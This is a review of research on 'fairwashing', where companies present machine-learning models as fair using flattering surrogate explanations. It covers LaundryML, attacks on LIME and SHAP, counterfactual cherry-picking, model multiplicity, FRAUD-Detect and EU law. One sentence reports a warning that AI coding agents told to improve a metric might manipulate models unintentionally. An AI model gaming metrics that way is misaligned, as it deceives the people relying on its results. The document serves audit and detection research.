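# Fairwashing in explainable AI research: how Ulrich Aïvodji's concept was received, extended and contested

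## The 2019 paper that defined fairwashing

Fairwashing is the practice of presenting a machine-learning model as fair when it is not. The term comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of complex models understandable to people, and goes back to a scenario in *Fairwashing* (2019) by Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues. A company uses a model to decide what its customers get, and it fears an audit because the model treats some groups worse than others. The auditor cannot see inside the model, so the company explains it with a second, much simpler model that anyone can read and that mostly gives the same decisions. The company has picked this second model because it looks fairer than the one in use. If the auditor accepts the explanation, the company passes the audit and keeps using the original model.

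Aïvodji, today an assistant professor of computer science at ÉTS Montréal, was then working with Sébastien Gambs at the Université du Québec à Montréal. Their four co-authors were Hiromi Arai, Olivier Fortineau, Satoshi Hara and Alain Tapp. The six defined fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". This broad definition mentions neither explanations nor fairness, and since about 2023 other researchers have stretched the word to cover ways of deceiving an audit that involve no explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues worded the definition slightly differently on Gambs's website, where the company promotes the perception "while it might not be the case". Under that wording, a company could fairwash without knowing whether its model is unfair. The difference doesn't affect the experiments, because the researchers had measured the unfairness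 of the models they started from.

It is hard to establish whether anyone used the word before 2019. It also appears in criticism of fair-trade labels. *Ethical Consumerism and Moral Economy*, an undated University of Manchester essay, refers to a Wageningen University campaign video that presents Fairtrade itself as "fairwashing". This use is unrelated to algorithms and may have come before or after the 2019 paper. Aïvodji and colleagues offered the definition as their own and cited no predecessor.

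### Explanations made after the fact

A black-box model is one whose workings the person judging it cannot see or follow, because the owner keeps them secret or because they are too complicated. One remedy is to build models simple enough to read, which requires the owner's cooperation. The other is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the decisions of an existing model. The explanation can be global, covering the model's whole behaviour, or it can cover a single decision about one person. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, explain single decisions.

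The scenario above relies on a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates the black box and serves as its explanation. People assume that what they read in the surrogate is also true of the black box. This inference is unreliable because many different surrogates can imitate one model tolerably well, and they need not be equally fair, so whoever chooses the surrogate can influence how fair the model looks. Aïvodji and colleagues used the name "rationalization" for finding a surrogate that agrees with the model's decisions but looks fairer than the model. The company is fairwashing when it then presents that surrogate as the explanation of its model.

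Two numbers describe such a surrogate. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate $c$ and the black-box model $b$ give the same decision, counted over a set of people $X$:

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{I}\big(c(x) = b(x)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 when the two decisions agree and 0 when they differ. For unfairness the authors took the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

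$$\text{unfairness} = \big|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)\big|$$

Here $\hat{y}=1$ is a favourable decision, and $s$ is a person's group for a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. A gap of zero counts as fair on this measure, even if the decisions are wrong.

Suppose five men and five women apply for a loan. The model approves four of the men and two of the women, so the approval rates are 0.8 and 0.4, a gap of 0.4. A surrogate copies the model's decisions, except that it approves one more woman and rejects one of the men the model approved. Both rates are now 0.6, so the gap is zero. The surrogate still agrees with the model on eight of the ten applicants, a fidelity of 0.8. An auditor who sees only the surrogate would see equal approval rates, even though the model rejected three of the five women and only one of the five men.

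The authors set no threshold for fidelity or unfairness. Formally, a rationalization need only be fairer than the model on some chosen measure. They wrote that it leads to fairwashing when its fidelity is "high" and its unfairness "significantly lower", but left readers to judge what both expressions mean.

### The experiment

Aïvodji and his colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, to show that such surrogates can be found. It searched for short rule lists with high fidelity and low unfairness. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person determines the decision, and a default applies if none fits.

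Aïvodji and colleagues tested their method on two datasets that fairness researchers often use because of their known biases. Adult Income comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. ProPublica Recidivism holds records of offenders in Florida from 2013 and 2014 and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and treated it as the black box. They then applied the forest to a separate set of people, called the suing group, who ask for an explanation. That explanation must fit the group's data and the decisions its members received.

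For each dataset, Aïvodji and colleagues started with several hundred candidate rule lists, kept those whose gap was at most half the forest's, and chose the one with the highest fidelity as the best.

| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 32,561 | 6,167 |
| Sensitive attribute | gender | race |
| Gap of the black-box model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gap of the best surrogate | 0.058 | 0.080 |
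| Fidelity of the best surrogate | 0.908 | 0.748 |
| FairML rank of the sensitive attribute, model | 2nd | 5th |
| FairML rank of the sensitive attribute, surrogate | last | 13th |

The last two rows come from FairML, an auditing tool that ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its decisions. FairML ranked gender second for the Adult forest and last for the surrogate rule list. An auditor with access to the forest would therefore have had good reason to be suspicious, while an auditor with access only to the rule list would have found a second, seemingly independent confirmation that the model was fair.

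The claim of high fidelity is reasonable for Adult Income, where the surrogate differs from the model on about one decision in eleven. It is doubtful for ProPublica, where even the best candidate at that level of fairness had a fidelity of 0.748, which means it differed from the model on one decision in four. If the members of the suing group compared the rule list with the decisions they had received, a quarter of them would find that it did not account for their own case.

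Most of this disagreement was unnecessary for the deception. A gap can be narrowed by changing decisions only in the smaller group. That group contains at most half the people, so the share of all decisions that must change is at most half the reduction in the gap. Changing 3.6% of decisions would therefore have been enough for Adult Income and 4.5% for ProPublica, but the surrogates differed from the forests on 9.2% and 25.2%, respectively. Much of the excess probably arose because a short rule list can only roughly copy a random forest, although fidelity also fell as the weight on fairness increased. An honest rule list of the same length would also be an imperfect copy, so low fidelity is a reason to distrust an explanation but poor evidence that somebody meant to deceive.

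The result holds beyond random forests and demographic parity. On Adult Income, Aïvodji and his colleagues also found usable surrogates with three other fairness measures and with three other kinds of black box, including a small neural network. They did not repeat these tests on ProPublica, where the main result was weaker.

"Fairwashing: the risk of rationalization" also covers individual complaints, where the company owes an explanation to one rejected person at a time and the surrogate has to match the model only on that person's decision. Aïvodji and his colleagues measured the surrogate's fairness among the tenth of the suing group most similar to the complainant. They tested every rejected person for whom the model's gap in this neighbourhood exceeded 0.05, which gave 2,634 women in the Adult suing group and 285 black people in the ProPublica one. With the heaviest weight on fairness,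 LaundryML found an explanation with a gap of exactly zero for each of the women. For each of the black people in the ProPublica group, it found one with a gap no more than half the model's.

This test is much easier to pass than the one for whole groups, although its figures look more impressive. A rule list that rejects everybody in the neighbourhood would pass, because it agrees with the complainant's rejection and has a gap of zero. Still, the result does show that a person who sees one explanation for one decision has almost no way to notice anything wrong, whereas members of a group can at least compare the explanations they receive.

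Aïvodji and his co-authors saw one possible sign of tampering. In preliminary experiments, the fidelity of the group explanations was slightly lower on people outside the suing group, presumably because LaundryML had fitted the rule lists to the people inside it. If more complainants joined, the explanation might fit them less well. The authors thought this could lead to ways of detecting rationalizations, and also to rationalizations that are harder to detect. Four of the six later tested the idea in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021).

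### What the law asks of an explanation

A company has a motive to fairwash only if someone can demand an explanation and a bad one is hard to reject. Aïvodji and colleagues believed that European law had created this situation. They read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as requiring explanations for automated decisions that significantly affect people. They also said it gave no precise directions on what makes an explanation valid, and called this a "legal loophole" that dishonest companies could exploit.

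Lawyers disputed whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and in 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the regulation explicitly mentions such a right only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble. The binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and, where a company may lawfully fully automate a significant decision, to human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

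The EU's highest court settled much of this in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing too low. The customer wanted to know why. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the judgment, the company responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used, and how. Providing only the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data.

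The ruling requires a company to explain the procedure it "actually applied". A rule list selected for its fair appearance is not that procedure, even if the two often agree. On its face, then, the ruling makes the explanation in the 2019 scenario unlawful, at least for decisions that fall under the GDPR. It does less to help customers detect such an explanation, because they still can't see the model. The Court also wants explanations to be concise and intelligible, which makes some simplification unavoidable and leaves room for a misleading surrogate. But a company that pleads trade secrets must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. In those cases an outsider could compare the explanation with the real procedure.

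Opinions differ on how much remains open. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the EU right "now has content". *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, welcomes the judgment but asks for official guidelines on explanations under the EU's AI Act, because BEUC fears "a purely formal obligation" without them. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* criticises current views of explanation for overlooking that an explanation may differ from how the system reaches its result, the possibility on which the 2019 paper rests.

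The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86 (current text in the European Commission's *Article 86*). A person can ask for an explanation of a decision that an organisation based on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one used for credit scoring or sorting job applications. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. Because the GDPR's rules centre on fully automated decisions, people will probably use Article 86 mainly for decisions that a human makes with the help of an AI system.

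It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, makes no exception for Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on those systems, including the section that determines which systems count as high-risk. For credit scoring, recruitment and the other uses on the same list, the postponed rules now start on 2 December 2027.

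Article 86 also omits the Court's phrase. It requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not expressly require an explanation of the procedure actually applied. BEUC argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" under the GDPR should also apply to the AI Act. Otherwise, a company could more easily defend a flattering surrogate under the AI Act than under the GDPR.

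## Manipulated explanations and the choice among equally good models, 2020 to 2026

Work in the two years after the 2019 experiments made it difficult to believe that other kinds of explanation were harder to abuse than rule lists, or that a fairwashed explanation could usually be detected. The 2019 experiments had left both possibilities open, since they used only rule lists and their result on recidivism was weak.

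### Attacks on other kinds of explanation

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely on race or gender, while LIME and SHAP mostly attributed the decisions to harmless features. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that, under a common assumption about data, for any classifier there is another that behaves identically on the data but whose explanations can be made to show almost anything. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) returned to readable surrogates in *How do I fool you?* and tested whether people believed misleading ones.

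These papers drew less on the 2019 paper than their subject suggests. Anders and colleagues adopted the term "fairwashing", but said their crucial inspiration was a paper by Juyeon Heo, Sunghwan Joo and Taesup Moon on manipulating neural networks to change their explanations. Slack and colleagues mentioned fairwashing only as related work. Lakkaraju and Bastani did not cite the 2019 paper, so their work probably arose in parallel.

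In the 2019 scenario, the company leaves its model unchanged and hands over a flattering explanation. Slack, Anders and their colleagues instead altered the model, so that an ordinary explanation tool produces a false explanation even when an honest auditor runs it. An auditor who distrusts the company's explanations therefore can't solve the problem just by producing their own.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how misleading explanations affect people's trust in a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model itself, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw a surrogate that left out race and gender and featured earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The surrogate had a fidelity of 98.2%. Each student saw one of four versions, so every percentage rests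 on about ten people, but the difference is too large to dismiss. In a further test, six participants could explore several explanations of the model, and only one trusted it.

They also proved that a surrogate can mislead with perfect fidelity. If a permitted feature reveals a forbidden one, a surrogate can use the permitted feature to reproduce every decision and hide the model's use of the forbidden one. A surrogate cannot hide the demographic parity gap without losing some fidelity, because copying every decision also copies the gap.

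### What one rejected person can check

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, asked what a customer can learn from a service that runs on somebody else's computer. They noted that the 2019 fairwashing paper had treated the same problem under the name "rationalization", but they made their own argument, using the example of a bouncer. A bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour will give another reason, such as white shoes. The rejected person can check that they are wearing white shoes and that the bouncer refused them, but not whether the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes.

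The proof is that for any person and any yes-or-no decision about them, half of all the rules that ignore the forbidden features give that decision. The company can present one of these rules as its reason, and nothing in that person's case will contradict it, so a single explanation, however detailed, is not enough to expose the lie.

Comparing cases can reveal that a model uses forbidden features. Le Merrer and Trédan looked for an "incoherent pair", two people who match on every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. Every model that uses forbidden features has at least one such pair, and no other model has any. These pairs can be hard to find, however. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers and swapped four sensitive features between customers: employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner.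 Swapping all four reversed 4.25% of the decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status reversed 0.27%.

They calculated that a tester would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding discrimination of the first size. Their detection rate implies that 107 pairs would be enough, and that 160 would give 99.9% confidence. A regulator or a consumer group could manage either number, but one rejected applicant realistically could not, and the company can limit how many queries it answers. The test also misses discrimination through a stand-in such as a postcode if the tester counts the postcode as legitimate.

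### The 2021 test of detection by falling fidelity

The 2019 hope that a fairwashed explanation would fit people outside the suing group less well was also based on comparing cases. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this hope on a much larger scale.

They used four datasets: a fuller version of Adult Income, a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, credit card users in Taiwan, and COMPAS, the Florida recidivism records from the earlier study. They trained four kinds of black box on each dataset: a neural network, a random forest, and AdaBoost and XGBoost, which combine many weak models into a strong one. The surrogates were logistic regressions (which add up weighted features), rule lists and decision trees. Besides the demographic parity gap, the team measured the gap between groups in false positives (predictive equality), in true positives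 (equal opportunity), and in both together (equalized odds).

For each combination they set 300 caps on unfairness and looked for the surrogate that best matched the model under each cap. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data and averaged the results. The last row of the table gives the fidelity of logistic-regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the model, whichever fairness measure the team used.

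| | Adult Income | Marketing | COMPAS | Default Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 48,842 | 41,175 | 6,150 | 29,986 |
| Groups compared | women and men | aged 30–60 and others | African-American and Caucasian | women and men |
| Demographic parity gap of the models | 0.16–0.17 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.24–0.28 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Fidelity of the fairer surrogates | over 92% | over 96% | over 81% | over 90% |

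These fidelity figures, which cover all the black boxes except XGBoost, remove much of the doubt left by the 2019 result on recidivism. Surrogates trained without the fairness caps were only slightly more faithful.

Some figures in the table are more impressive than others. On Default Credit, the models had almost no gap to hide. High fidelity is also easy to achieve when a model accepts few people, because a surrogate that rejects everyone will agree with it in most cases. COMPAS has the lowest fidelity but is arguably the most serious case, because the surrogates there hid at least half of a large gap.

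The team then measured the same surrogates on people outside the suing group, whose data had not been used to fit them. Fidelity and unfairness barely changed. Some surrogates became noticeably less faithful, so an auditor who checked for a drop in fidelity would catch a few, but most would pass. Aïvodji and colleagues explained that fitting a fairwashed surrogate is an ordinary learning task, in which the surrogate learns to match the model's decisions within a fairness limit. Methods that help models stay fair on new people therefore also work for fairwashed surrogates. The company can reuse the same explanation for later complainants.

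A second test covered companies that replace their model. If explanations given before the change no longer fit the new model, that would be another warning sign. The researchers fitted surrogates to one black box and compared them with the other three. On Adult Income, with a cap of 0.05 on the false-positive gap, a surrogate that matched the neural network on 95% of cases matched the others on 93% to 95%. Some combinations did not transfer within the cap.

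This result is not very surprising, because all four models had learned the same task from the same data, and a surrogate that closely follows one model must also follow any other model that mostly agrees with it. A real update that brought in new data or a new policy could produce a larger drop, but it would also lower the fidelity of honest explanations. The researchers concluded that detecting manipulation from changes in fidelity alone was not viable, or at least very difficult. They suggested looking for low fidelity in particular subgroups, an approach used the following year in the detection method FRAUD-Detect.

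### The Rashomon set

If fidelity does not reveal fairwashing after the fact, it may still be possible to estimate beforehand how much room a company has for it. The useful concept here is the Rashomon set, named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of a samurai's death. It contains all models of a given kind that perform almost as well as a reference model, usually the best one:

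$$R(\mathcal{F}, f^*, \tau) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid L(f) \leq (1+\tau)\,L(f^*) \}$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, such as all logistic regressions, and $f^*$ is the reference model. $L$ measures error, and $\tau$ is the relative increase in error one will accept. For surrogates, error means disagreement with the black box. If the best surrogate disagrees with the black box on 5% of cases and $\tau$ is 0.2, the set contains every surrogate that disagrees on at most 6%.

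Fairwashing means showing the auditor a member of this set that is fairer than the black box. To measure how much fairwashing is possible, Aïvodji and colleagues borrowed a method from Amanda Coston, Ashesh Rambachan and Alexandra Chouldechova. The method reverses the earlier search by fixing how much a surrogate may disagree with the black box, then looking for the least and most unfair surrogates within that limit. Fairwashing fails at that level of fidelity if even the fairest surrogate is about as unfair as the black box, but the risk is high if the range of unfairness extends close to zero.

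The team computed these ranges for fidelities from 70% to 98%. For logistic-regression surrogates of a neural network, the range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits the earlier finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult. The researchers did not explain the difference. One likely cause is that COMPAS has only 11 features after conversion into yes-or-no form, compared with 40 for Adult, which leaves fewer ways to build a different surrogate that still matches the COMPAS model.

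Wide variation in fairness among equally accurate models can be useful, because an honest developer can choose the fairest without losing accuracy. Unlike a fairwasher, this developer puts the fairer model into use.

### Picking the explanation

A company may not need a specially built surrogate either. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, started from the "disagreement problem", in which different methods, and sometimes different runs of the same method, give different explanations for the same decision. Their main example is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. They compared the output of several counterfactual algorithms for one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm recommended 24 more in other investments, another recommended a bank account, and a third recommended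 changing nearly everything, including the applicant's sex.

The company can choose whichever answer suits it without altering the model or saying anything false. Goethals and colleagues called fairwashing the most studied motive for doing so and listed others, including avoiding blame and steering customers towards profitable products. In one of their scenarios, the company discriminates through the advice itself, giving favoured applicants easy steps and telling the rest to double their income.

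Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed a strict definition of cherry-picking. A company has a set of possible explanations and a rule for ranking them, for instance that fewer changes are better, and it cherry-picks if it gives any explanation except the top-ranked one. Suppose a woman was refused a loan that she would have got if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked two years longer, or if she had been a man. Under the rule of fewest changes, the company should give her the second explanation, and it cherry-picks if it gives her the first.

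An auditor who knows only the explanations can rarely establish this, because almost any explanation could be the best under some model, method and ranking rule. Access to the full declared procedure helps only to a limited extent. In one trial on Adult data, Hinns and colleagues simulated a company that secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked ten cases found nothing wrong, while one who checked 100 found eight that revealed the manipulation.

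Quality scores did not reliably reveal manipulation either. Hinns and colleagues generated explanations with and without the sensitive features, using 100 matched pairs of random settings. In 25 pairs, the explanations without those features needed fewer changes on average. Rerunning a company's declared procedure also cannot rule out manipulation, since the company may have tried several procedures and declared only the one whose results it liked. The researchers therefore recommended fixing the method, ranking rule and random settings in advance, preferably through industry-wide standards.

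Such standards would have to close a gap in their definition. Under it, a company that openly adopts the rule "never mention gender" and follows it is not cherry-picking, even though the rejected woman learns no more than before. The researchers assumed that the ranking rule was sound and left the question of its fairness to others.

### Picking the model

The same freedom exists one step earlier, when a company chooses the model it will use. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, studied developers who exploit it to get a particular result, such as a rejection they want to defend in court. They distinguished soft manipulation, in which the developer trains many plausible models and keeps the most convenient one, from hard manipulation, in which the developer edits a finished model directly. What an auditor can discover depends on what the developer must disclose:

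| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model picked by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | passes | passes |
| The above and the right to query the model | passes | passes |
| The above and training data and code | identified | passes |
| The above and a search plan registered in advance | identified | identified |

The table assumes that developers avoid outright lies, which carry penalties, but describe what they did only vaguely. Disclosed code and data expose an edit because they lead back to the original model, but they do not expose a search, since the chosen model really does result from them. Only a plan written beforehand shows which other models the developer was supposed to consider.

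Chou and colleagues tested searching with roughly 2,400 to 2,800 trained models per dataset. They kept the models whose error was within 1% of that of a model chosen in good faith, and counted the people whose decision was reversed by at least one of them. The share was 4.6% on Adult, 12.8% among applicants for home-equity credit, 38.4% on COMPAS and 48.5% among German loan applicants. Adding checks on further performance measures and on group fairness reduced these shares to between 3.4% and 35%. No single model reversed all these decisions, so the figures are more relevant to disputes over one person than to disputes over whole groups. Editing, by contrast, could reverse almost any individual decision with hardly any effect on measured performance.

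This differs somewhat from fairwashing in the 2019 sense, because the company really uses the model it shows. But the auditor faces a similar difficulty, since seeing one acceptable model reveals nothing about the alternatives. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidelines and standards and 11 court rulings, and found no setting that required developers to register a search plan. For models that change constantly, they recommended keeping dated versions so that a company cannot defend an old decision with a new model. They also warned that AI coding agents told to improve a metric might manipulate models in these ways without anyone intending it.

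### The case against post-hoc explanations

Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg stated their general conclusion in the title of their 2022 paper, *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts*. According to Goethals and colleagues, the paper argues that a complex model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so every explanation method must rely on its own assumptions. Having several explanations is useful to colleagues debugging a model. But a bank and a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination have opposed interests, so the bank will choose the explanation that protects it.

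The best reply is to take away the bank's choice. A regulator could prescribe the method and settings, as Hinns and colleagues recommend, or applicants could receive several explanations at once. A small test in which only one of six people trusted the biased bail model gives the second idea some support. But neither remedy deals with a model altered to fool the prescribed tools, as in the attacks on LIME and SHAP. The remedies work only if someone independent can also examine the model, and an auditor with that access could measure unfairness directly and would need the explanation less.

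Cynthia Rudin had already gone further in 2019, arguing that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of explanations of black boxes. According to Slack and colleagues, she objects that post-hoc explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model and that they show correlations instead of its actual computation. With an interpretable model, the auditor reads the same model the company uses, so there is no separate explanation to falsify.

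The fairwashing experiments unexpectedly support this proposal. A company with a simple, fairer surrogate that agrees with its model on 92% of cases could consider using the surrogate instead of the model. It is unclear how much accuracy the company would lose. The random forest on Adult Income classified 86% of people correctly, so such a surrogate would classify at least 78% correctly, and probably more, because it would be right in some of the cases where the two disagree. On COMPAS the same calculation guarantees less than 50%, which is no reassurance. Lakkaraju and Bastani considered complex models preferable in many situations because of their accuracy.

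A stronger reply to Rudin is that a readable model can still be unfair in ways that are hard to detect. Slack and colleagues cite earlier work by Andrew Selbst, Solon Barocas, Joshua Kroll and others, who found that bias is difficult to detect even in a fully transparent model when harmless-looking features correlate with sensitive ones. A developer can also search through many readable models for a convenient one. Readability is therefore not proof of fairness, but this is no argument for black boxes, which have the same problems and can also be given false explanations.

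## Detecting or preventing a fairwashed explanation, 2022 to 2026

In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues named detecting fairwashing as a goal for later work, but by 2021 they had mostly found reasons to think it would be hard. Aïvodji and Gambs then joined a larger group, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, that tried a different signal. In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues considered which group benefits when a surrogate disagrees with the model, as well as how often the two disagree.

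Their scenario follows the 2019 one. The auditor has the suing group's data and decisions and can query the surrogate but not the model.

### Why honest surrogates tend to look too fair

Since the surrogate's job is to copy the model, the researchers treated the model's decisions as the correct answers. Let $T$ be the share of the model's acceptances that the surrogate repeats (its true positive rate), and $F$ the share of the model's rejections that the surrogate turns into acceptances (its false positive rate). If the model accepts a share $p$ of a group, the surrogate accepts $pT + (1-p)F$ of it. Subtracting this rate for group 1 from the rate for group 0, and replacing $p_1$ with $p_0 - \Delta_b$, gives

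$$\Delta_c = \Delta_b\,(T_1 - F_1) + (T_0 - T_1)\,p_0 + (F_0 - F_1)(1 - p_0)$$

Here $\Delta_b = p_0 - p_1$ is the model's demographic parity gap and $\Delta_c$ is the surrogate's. Both gaps are signed, so a positive gap means group 0 does better. The term with $\Delta_b$ is the model's gap scaled down, and the rest of the formula depends on whether the surrogate's errors differ between the two groups.

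A hypothetical model accepts 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a gap of 0.20. An honest surrogate that reproduces 90% of the acceptances and 90% of the rejections in both groups accepts 58% of group 0 and 42% of group 1, a gap of 0.16. The gap shrinks without any manipulation because group 0 has more acceptances to lose by mistake, and group 1 has more rejections that a mistake can turn into acceptances.

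Shamsabadi and colleagues concluded from this that "completely eliminating fairwashing is impossible" when the model itself has a gap, which is a stronger claim than their proof supports. The proof shows that a surrogate with equal error rates in both groups understates the gap unless its fidelity is perfect, an exception they set aside as trivial. It does not cover surrogates with unequal error rates, which can reproduce the gap exactly. Suppose the surrogate wrongly rejects five and wrongly accepts five of every hundred people in each group. It still accepts 60% of one group and 40% of the other, so its gap is the true 0.20, although its fidelity is again only 90%. Other errors would make the surrogate look less fair than the model. The researchers excluded this last case by assumption because no company would want to show such a surrogate.

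The identity therefore supports a weaker claim, that imperfect copying tends to hide part of a gap. This is consistent with the experiments, in which honest surrogates usually, but not always, looked fairer than their models. The stronger claim has spread nevertheless, and Hinns and colleagues, for instance, cite the paper for the statement that fairwashing "cannot be completely eliminated in general".

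### FRAUD-Detect

A company that wants its surrogate to look perfectly fair has to cancel the shrunken copy of the gap. It can do so only by having the surrogate reject more people from the favoured group, accept more from the other group, or both. FRAUD-Detect, the method that Shamsabadi and colleagues built on this observation, looks for the resulting difference in errors. For each group, the auditor computes $T$, $F$ and their complements $1-T$ and $1-F$, then compares the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

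$$D = \sum_{r} r_0 \ln \frac{r_0}{r_1}$$

The sum runs over the four rates, where $r_0$ is the rate in group 0 and $r_1$ is the same rate in group 1. $D$ is zero when the two groups have identical rates. If $D$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

The table applies this to the invented model with acceptance rates of 60% and 40%. It uses natural logarithms and the unscaled rates, although the four rates add up to 2. Scaling them to add up to 1 would halve the divergences.

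| | Honest, equal error rates | Honest, errors cancel out | Fairwashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ in groups 0 and 1 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.92 and 0.88 | 0.80 and 0.95 |
| $F$ in groups 0 and 1 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.13 and 0.08 | 0.05 and 0.20 |
| Surrogate's acceptance rates | 58% and 42% | 60% and 40% | 50% and 50% |
| Surrogate's gap | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fidelity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Divergence | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

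The fairwashed surrogate has a fidelity of 0.86 in each group, so an auditor who compared only fidelity between the groups would miss the fairwashing, which shows up in the direction of the errors. But the honest surrogate with the correct gap scores slightly worse than the honest one that understates it. FRAUD-Detect measures uneven errors, which are only loosely related to how much of the gap a surrogate conceals.

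The same identity gives the method its best theoretical support. When the error rates are equal in both groups, the surrogate's gap can be zero only if the model has no gap or if $T = F$. In the second case, the surrogate's decisions are unrelated to the model's. A company therefore can't completely hide the model's gap with a useful surrogate and also keep the divergence at zero. How much of the gap it can hide at a small divergence depends on the data and the threshold.

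### Where to set the threshold

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, Adult Income and the Portuguese marketing data. They used the same four kinds of black box as in 2021, with logistic regressions and decision trees as surrogates. The divergence generally rose as the surrogate's gap shrank. In one COMPAS example, halving the gap of decision trees that imitated a random forest quadrupled the divergence.

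They then assumed the company knew about the detector. This informed adversary searched the Rashomon set of high-fidelity surrogates for the one with the smallest gap among those whose divergence stayed below the threshold. On COMPAS, an AdaBoost model had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the adversary found a surrogate with no gap that would have passed the detector. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could reach was 0.107.

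The paper presents this as robustness and says a company trying to evade detection "only achieves parity gaps greater than 10%". That holds only for the stricter thresholds. Even at 0.1, the company could conceal half the disparity, which might be enough to get it under a legal limit.

A strict threshold also flags mildly fairwashed surrogates. For logistic regressions imitating AdaBoost on COMPAS, the same combination as in the adversary test, the average divergence was 0.101 at 5% fairwashing and 0.164 at 50%. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore flag many surrogates at 5%, the mildest degree listed. On the marketing data, decision trees imitating AdaBoost averaged 0.035 at 5% and 0.034 at 50%, so no threshold would have reliably separated the two degrees. On Adult Income, the adversary's search did not reach the smallest possible gap, so a more capable adversary might do better there than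 the results suggest.

No single threshold can suit all of these cases. An auditor could fit an honest surrogate to the suing group's decisions and use its divergence as a baseline, which would at least show how uneven an ordinary surrogate's errors are on the same data. But honest surrogates can also differ from one another, and the auditor would still need to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

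### Intent, and what the auditor already knows

Shamsabadi and colleagues defined the "fairwashing violation" as the model's gap minus the surrogate's. Under this definition, an honest surrogate with a gap of 0.16 counts as fairwashing a model with a gap of 0.20. The 2019 phrase "promoting the false perception" suggests something a person does, and most readers would read it as an accusation. The 2022 paper addresses this by distinguishing accidental from malicious fairwashing and using the threshold to separate them. The divergence alone can't separate them, because a simple surrogate may also make uneven errors when one group is small or hard to model.

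Motive arguably shouldn't matter much. An explanation that hides a fifth of a disparity misleads people whether or not anyone intended it, and a regulator could reject it without accusing the company of anything. I think this is right for regulation, but it weakens the case for FRAUD-Detect.

 If only the understatement matters, the auditor should measure the understatement.

The auditor may already be able to do so. This objection follows from the paper's set-up, not from a published critique. FRAUD-Detect requires the decisions that members of the suing group received, together with each member's group. From the same records, the auditor can count acceptances and compute the model's gap among these people. In the invented example, the records would show acceptance rates of 60% and 40% while the surrogate accepts 50% of both groups, so the auditor could see the problem without computing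 a divergence. Shamsabadi and colleagues considered comparing the model's gap with the surrogate's but rejected the idea because innocent design choices can also make the two differ, although such choices can make the errors uneven as well.

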